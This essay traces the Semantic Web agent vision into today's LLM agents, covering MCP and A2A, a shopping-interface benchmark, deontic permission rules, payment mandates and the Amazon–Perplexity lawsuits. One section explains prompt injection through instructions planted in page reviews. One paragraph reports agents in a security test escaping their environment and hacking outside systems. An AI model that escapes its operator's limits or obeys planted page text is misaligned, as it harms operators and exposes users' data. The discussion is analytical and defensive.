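Before LLMs came into wide use, Hogan considered the objection that machine learning would make markup redundant. He replied that learned systems were specialised and needed extensive training data for each task, and that arranging Lucy's mother's physiotherapy from unstructured pages would take a general form of AI "as yet without precedent". His reply is less convincing now that a single LLM can read a clinic's page, interpret a loosely worded request and operate a booking form.

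Petrova and colleagues organize their history of web agents around changes in where meaning is stored. In the 1990s, designers put the meaning of messages into the platforms on which agents ran. The Semantic Web put it into published data, and LLMs hold it in what they have learned. On this account, the main bottleneck had been the agents, which could not reason well enough to be useful, so people had little reason to adopt complicated standards for them.

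Petrova and colleagues also measured how often each approach appeared in computer science publications. "Semantic web service" peaked at 142.5 works per 100,000 in 2008. "Agentic AI", today's name for systems in which an LLM plans steps and uses tools, reached 272.7 in 2025 and 806.6 in the first five months of 2026. Different search terms change the figures but not their order. The figures measure researchers' attention and cannot show whether the early agents failed because they reasoned poorly or because too few pages were annotated.

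Hogan, Lassila and Hendler concede that the 2001 hope of building agents from explicit knowledge alone now looks too optimistic. They think it is equally optimistic to build agents purely from learned models and then trust them with important decisions, such as those about healthcare. They favour a neurosymbolic approach, which combines learned models with explicit knowledge and logic. They also expect the old problems of semantic web services, such as finding and combining services, to return with the new agents. The paper is a short position statement and includes no experiment showing that the combination works better.

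### MCP and A2A beside Hendler's three parts

Two recent protocols do some of the jobs Hendler assigned to service advertisement, description and logic. Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect AI agents to outside tools and data. Google followed in April 2025 with the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets agents from different makers find and communicate with each other.

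Services still advertise themselves to agents, as Hendler proposed, but in a looser form. An MCP server sends the agent a list of its tools, each with a name and usually a description in ordinary language. An A2A agent publishes a "card" listing its skills in much the same way. Developers expect the LLM to recognize that roses are flowers without the ontology that Hendler's programs needed.

The kind of service description Hendler envisioned exists only in part. An MCP tool specifies the inputs it requires, so an agent ordering a hamster could see that it lacked a phone number. But each tool is described separately, and the protocol does not require a description of the whole ordering process like Hendler's finite-state machine, so the agent has to work out the sequence itself. A2A defines a set of task states, including one for when a remote agent is waiting for more information. These states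 are the same for every kind of task, so a customer cannot use them to find out in advance what a particular shop will ask.

Service logic has the weakest counterpart. An MCP server can attach hints to a tool, such as that the tool only reads data or may delete something, but under the specification agents should not rely on hints from servers they do not trust. Neither protocol has a standard rule for when a payment is made. Visa, Mastercard and Stripe have been developing separate payment protocols for agents.

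Chrome for Developers' *When to use WebMCP and MCP* describes a related proposal, WebMCP, a browser standard that would let web pages offer such tools to an agent in the browser through JavaScript or HTML attributes. Unlike SHOE's tags, which mostly recorded facts, WebMCP labels actions. In slides for a 2025 W3C event, Lingyan Zhao preferred this approach to agents that read the screen, because a page's meaning is not explicit in its layout, interpreting it is slow and expensive, and the results are unpredictable. Zhao would keep screen-reading as a fallback.

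### The same shopping tasks through four interfaces

Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2026), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, tested how much the interface matters. They set up four simulated electronics shops with 4,421 product offers and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding every offer for a certain processor or buying a given product. The agents reached the shops in four ways:

- **HTML:** the agent clicked links and filled in forms on ordinary pages.
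- **RAG** (retrieval-augmented generation): a search engine indexed the plain text of the pages, with the HTML markup removed, and the agent searched the index. For purchases it had ready-made functions.
- **MCP:** each shop offered its own search, basket and checkout tools, with its own names and data formats.
- **NLWeb:** each shop accepted questions in ordinary language and answered with schema.org data. Purchases went through MCP tools.

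A task counted as complete only if the agent's answer, or the final state of the shop, was exactly right. With OpenAI's GPT-5 as the model, the completion rates were:

| Interface | All tasks | Specific product | Vague request | Cheapest offer | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 69% | 74% | 60% | 75% | 67% |
| RAG | 79% | 83% | 74% | 72% | 93% |
| MCP | 73% | 87% | 47% | 69% | 93% |
| NLWeb | 73% | 87% | 53% | 65% | 93% |

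The agents that used ordinary HTML pages were much slower and more expensive. A longer account of the test (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) reports averages across four models. A task cost $0.52 through HTML, $0.27 through MCP and $0.10 through either RAG or NLWeb. It took nearly five minutes through HTML and about one minute through each of the others.

These results count against the strongest form of Hendler's argument. The most successful agent found products in plain text, and even the agent that clicked through pages built for people completed more than two-thirds of its tasks. That agent also did better than the ones using MCP and NLWeb on vague requests and on finding the cheapest offer. A shared vocabulary did not raise the overall completion rate, since agents did no better with NLWeb's schema.org answers than with MCP's assorted formats. It may have saved money, although NLWeb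 also differs from MCP in how the agent asks questions.

Hendler's case holds up for purchases. All three agents that could call a purchase function completed 93% of these tasks, while the HTML agent had trouble with navigation and forms. Hendler had wanted shops to publish the steps of a sale for this reason, although the functions in the test did not need an ontology. The RAG agent was one of the three, so its overall lead does not come from plain text alone.

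The comparison reflects differences in search as well as the difference between markup and text. The HTML agent relied on each shop's own search box, the MCP and NLWeb agents had a more advanced search, and the RAG agent could search all four shops at once. There were only 15 purchase tasks, and the models date from 2025, so newer ones may handle forms better. Steiner and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Song and colleagues with a similar result, in which agents with good programming interfaces had a 15% higher success rate than agents that browsed.

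The researchers built the interfaces themselves, so the test does not show whether real shops would build them. Steiner and colleagues consider widespread adoption uncertain because development and maintenance take work, which was also one of the hurdles that Halevy and colleagues saw in 2009. Indexing plain text requires no new work from the shops, but the search engine must revisit them repeatedly to have current prices. The test also drew on markup, because the researchers took the simulated shops' product offers from real shops' pages, where schema.org annotations had made them easy to extract.

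## How much may an agent decide for its user?

Even an agent that reads every page correctly needs limits on what it may do without asking. Hendler's answers on where to set them varied. His 1999 essay for *Nature*'s website, *Is There an Intelligent Agent in Your Future?*, compared a web agent to a travel agent. As he summed up the comparison in 2001, the agent looks for ways to meet the user's need and offers a choice between them instead of doing everything for the user. A travel agent, for example, might list several flights or suggest the train. The fishing boat captain's agent works this way, giving him five options and letting him decide.

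The 2001 article also describes agents running online services "without user intervention". The two ideas are compatible if the user picks an option and the agent then fills in the forms. But Hendler did not limit agents to this. In his example of the $30 debt, the second agent checks the proof and allows the transfer of funds without a person's approval. In the *Scientific American* story, Pete and Lucy approve their mother's appointments, but Lucy's agent has already agreed to pay a finding service without consulting her.

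Even an agent that only offers choices has some power over the result. The captain could pick the Coast Guard plane because it was on the list, and a travel agent who never mentions trains has more or less decided that the customer will fly.

### Five requirements for a real agent

By 2026 Hendler was asking for more than a list of options. An agent, in the paper he wrote with Aidan Hogan and Ora Lassila, should be able to make decisions and act independently on someone else's behalf. Hogan and colleagues think that the new "agentic" systems do not really do this. They give five requirements for agents that could serve Pete and Lucy:

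1. Pete and Lucy have unrestricted access to their own personal data.
2. They control that data, including what their agents may see and use, and under what policies.
3. The agents use the data, within those policies, to make decisions and act on the web.
4. The agents can do the same when they deal with other agents.
5. The agents earn their users' trust. They are reliable, effective and aligned with their users, and they can verify and explain their workings.

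The first two do not depend on how capable the AI is. A better language model would not give Lucy her mother's medical records if the hospital kept them in a closed system. Hendler discussed a similar obstacle in a podcast, Knowledge Graph Insights' *Jim Hendler* (2026). According to its notes, nobody has fully carried out the 2001 vision of agents, partly because the big internet companies' systems do not work well together. Hogan and colleagues believe many of the necessary pieces exist, such as Solid, a project that lets users control the data their applications use. They want researchers to put these pieces together.

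In a July 2026 interview, *From the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, Lassila made the related complaint that today's systems are not agents as researchers defined them in the 1990s. He thinks true autonomy will require planning techniques. He also thinks people can hold a system accountable only if they know what knowledge its answers are based on and can correct it. LLM agents do plan, usually by writing out their next steps in ordinary language. This method is more flexible than that of SHOP2, the planner Hendler and colleagues used to combine web services, but it is harder to check.

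Lassila would use LLMs mainly to interpret language, and take the answers from a source he controls. He holds a January 2026 patent on one way to do this. The user writes a query in SPARQL, the standard query language for RDF, and an LLM converts the information it contains into a knowledge graph that the query can run on. People can then inspect the facts behind an answer. They still need to check those facts, because the graph will contain the model's mistakes until somebody finds them.

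### Ability and permission

Hogan and colleagues also write that current agentic AI concentrates on automating simple tasks, but this is out of date as a description of what the models can do. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person needs for it. In March 2025 METR put this "time horizon" at about an hour for the best models, and found that it had been doubling about every seven months. It has grown much longer since.

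The charge is stronger if "simple" refers to how many parties a task involves. Hogan and colleagues contrast simple tasks with "the complex interaction of agents and websites" in the original vision. METR's tasks are largely software problems, and a programmer can work for days without dealing with an insurer, a clinic and a brother who dislikes driving in rush hour. Failure also does more harm in some settings than in others. A programmer can run an agent's faulty code, see the error and tell the agent to try again, but a patient whose agent books the wrong treatment may not find out until she reaches the clinic.

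A time horizon measures competence, but a competent agent may still lack the authority to act. An agent could easily move Pete's less important appointments, but they are his, and in the story he has to accept the change first. Lucy could give an agent full authority to choose a clinic, and it might still choose badly. Better models can help an agent choose well, but they don't determine what Pete has agreed to.

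An agent can act independently without acting on its operator's behalf. GMU CARE's *Agentic AI* (2026), a policy brief from George Mason University, describes a security test in July 2026 in which a large group of OpenAI's agents got out of their closed environment and onto the internet. They then hacked into outside systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face. It is hard to deny that these agents could make decisions and act independently. But they failed the other half of Hogan and colleagues' definition, since an agent that breaks out of its operator's limits is no longer acting on the operator's behalf in any useful sense.

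### Rules about what an agent must and must not do

In 2001 Hendler pointed to deontic logics, which are logics of obligation and permission, as a way to state what an agent can do and when. Hogan and colleagues return to the idea, hoping it will let users keep control of their agents, stop agents from breaking the rules when they deal with each other, and let websites recognise and comply with a user's wishes.

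In its standard form, deontic logic starts from one operator, O, for what must happen, and defines the other two from it:

- Forbidden: `F(p) = O(not p)`. The agent must not do p.
- Permitted: `P(p) = not O(not p)`. The agent may do p, because p is not forbidden.

As an invented example, suppose Lucy gives her agent three rules. It may make a tentative reservation (`P(reserve)`). It must not share her mother's diagnosis with the rating service (`F(share_diagnosis)`). It must ask her before it confirms a booking (`O(confirm -> asked)`). The last rule is equivalent to `F(confirm and not asked)`, so a program can check it just before the agent confirms a booking.

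Suppose the clinic charges $40 for cancelling a tentative reservation, and Lucy's rules do not mention fees. If the agent is allowed to do anything she has not forbidden, it might incur the fee. If it is allowed to do only what she has permitted, it will avoid the fee but keep interrupting her with questions. Either policy can be stated precisely in logic, but Lucy or the agent's designer has to choose one.

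An LLM that has Lucy's rules in its instructions may still break them, so a separate program should check each action and block the forbidden ones. The program must be able to determine what each action does, because clicking a button marked "Continue" might open another form or charge a card. Hendler's service logic would have helped it tell the difference. Without that logic, a check on spending may have to rely on an LLM's reading of the page or on controls at the point of payment.

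### Who answers for the agent?

Hogan and colleagues point out that people have used agents since at least the Code of Hammurabi, around 1750 BCE. They also mention Confucian, rabbinical, Hindu and Roman traditions. They argue that in all of these, the agent shared responsibility with whoever had empowered it.

Hendler and his two co-authors joke that their software agents are "less fleshy" than human ones, but the difference matters for responsibility. A human agent who loses a client's money can repay it or go to prison. A program can do neither, so its share of the responsibility has to fall on its maker, the company that runs it or the user. The paper does not propose a way to divide it. Hendler chaired the global Technology Policy Council of the ACM, a professional society for computing, from 2021 to 2024, but the ACM had no part in the paper's claim about shared responsibility.

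### Pages that give orders

The signatures and proofs proposed as safeguards in 2001 dealt mainly with false statements. An agent built on an LLM can also mistake the text of a web page for its user's request, because it receives both as ordinary language. Someone can therefore plant instructions in a page for the agent to drop its task or do something else. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

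Hendler did not foresee the risk that an agent would mistake content it reads for a new instruction, and his design was much less exposed to it. A dishonest pet shop could publish a false price in its markup, and the agent might pay too much, but the program could not interpret the price as an instruction. The risk comes from the flexibility that lets LLM agents work without markup.

Signatures offer little protection, because an honest shop may sign a page where a customer has planted the instructions in a review. The first of the five requirements increases the danger, because an agent with unrestricted access to Lucy's data can leak more of it. The policies in the second requirement help if they operate outside the model. For example, a program that blocks any message containing the diagnosis can keep it from leaking even when the LLM follows the planted instructions.

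### Proving that the user agreed

Hendler foresaw that agents would require evidence before paying each other. His example proof shows that a user owes $30 for a book, but not that the user wanted it. The proof would still succeed if the user's agent had ordered the book by mistake.

Newer payment schemes are meant to supply the missing evidence. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google introduced in September 2025, users sign digital "mandates". A user who is present approves the final basket, while one who will be away can sign conditions in advance, such as a price limit. Someone who wants a hamster from Mary's shop might sign for one hamster at no more than $25. If the agent orders one for $20, others can check the order against the signed conditions instead of relying on the agent's account.

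Hendler's proof concerns whether the buyer owes the money, and the mandate concerns whether the buyer authorised the purchase. A careful designer would use both. Neither would show that the agent chose well, since a misleading page could still lead it to buy the wrong animal for $24.

### Shops that refuse agents

Mary marks up her site because she expects agents and search tools to bring her customers. Amazon, by contrast, sued Perplexity in November 2025, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Retail Insight Network reports that a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, and that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the order on hold during the appeal.

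The appeals court threw out the injunction on 4 August. Its decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, because the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Comet runs on the user's machine. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges held that the assistant is a tool and not a person, so the user is the one who accesses Amazon. A claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

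Perplexity compared the assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity had described the assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The judges did not decide which comparison was better, although the answer matters greatly to how much the agent decides. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) quotes them as saying that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

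The court attributed the access to the user alone, rather than dividing responsibility in the way Hogan and colleagues describe. But according to Retail Insight Network, it limited its ruling to the facts before it and set no general principles for agentic AI. A court might rule differently on an agent that visited Amazon from its maker's own servers.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling still allows Amazon to set rules for its site through its terms of service, and Amazon has turned to those terms. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes an amended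 complaint of 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

Amazon began blocking Muse, an assistant made by Meta. It told Muse's users that access by an unauthorised AI agent violates the conditions they agreed to as customers. Amazon complains that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details, though Meta said at the launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also objects that agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages, so it has a commercial interest in people browsing for themselves, besides any concern for their security.

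The 2001 vision covers part of this dispute. Digital signatures could let an agent identify itself, and Lucy's agent passes access certificates to Pete's. But Hendler's comparison with a travel agent involved only the agent and the traveller. Constantin reports that an Amazon spokesperson now makes a different point with the travel comparison, saying that online travel agencies respect an airline's decision about whether to take part.

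In Hendler's design, a shop could keep most agents from placing orders by leaving out the service description. LLM agents can use the pages published for people, so a shop that wants to keep them out now has to detect and block them, or go to court.
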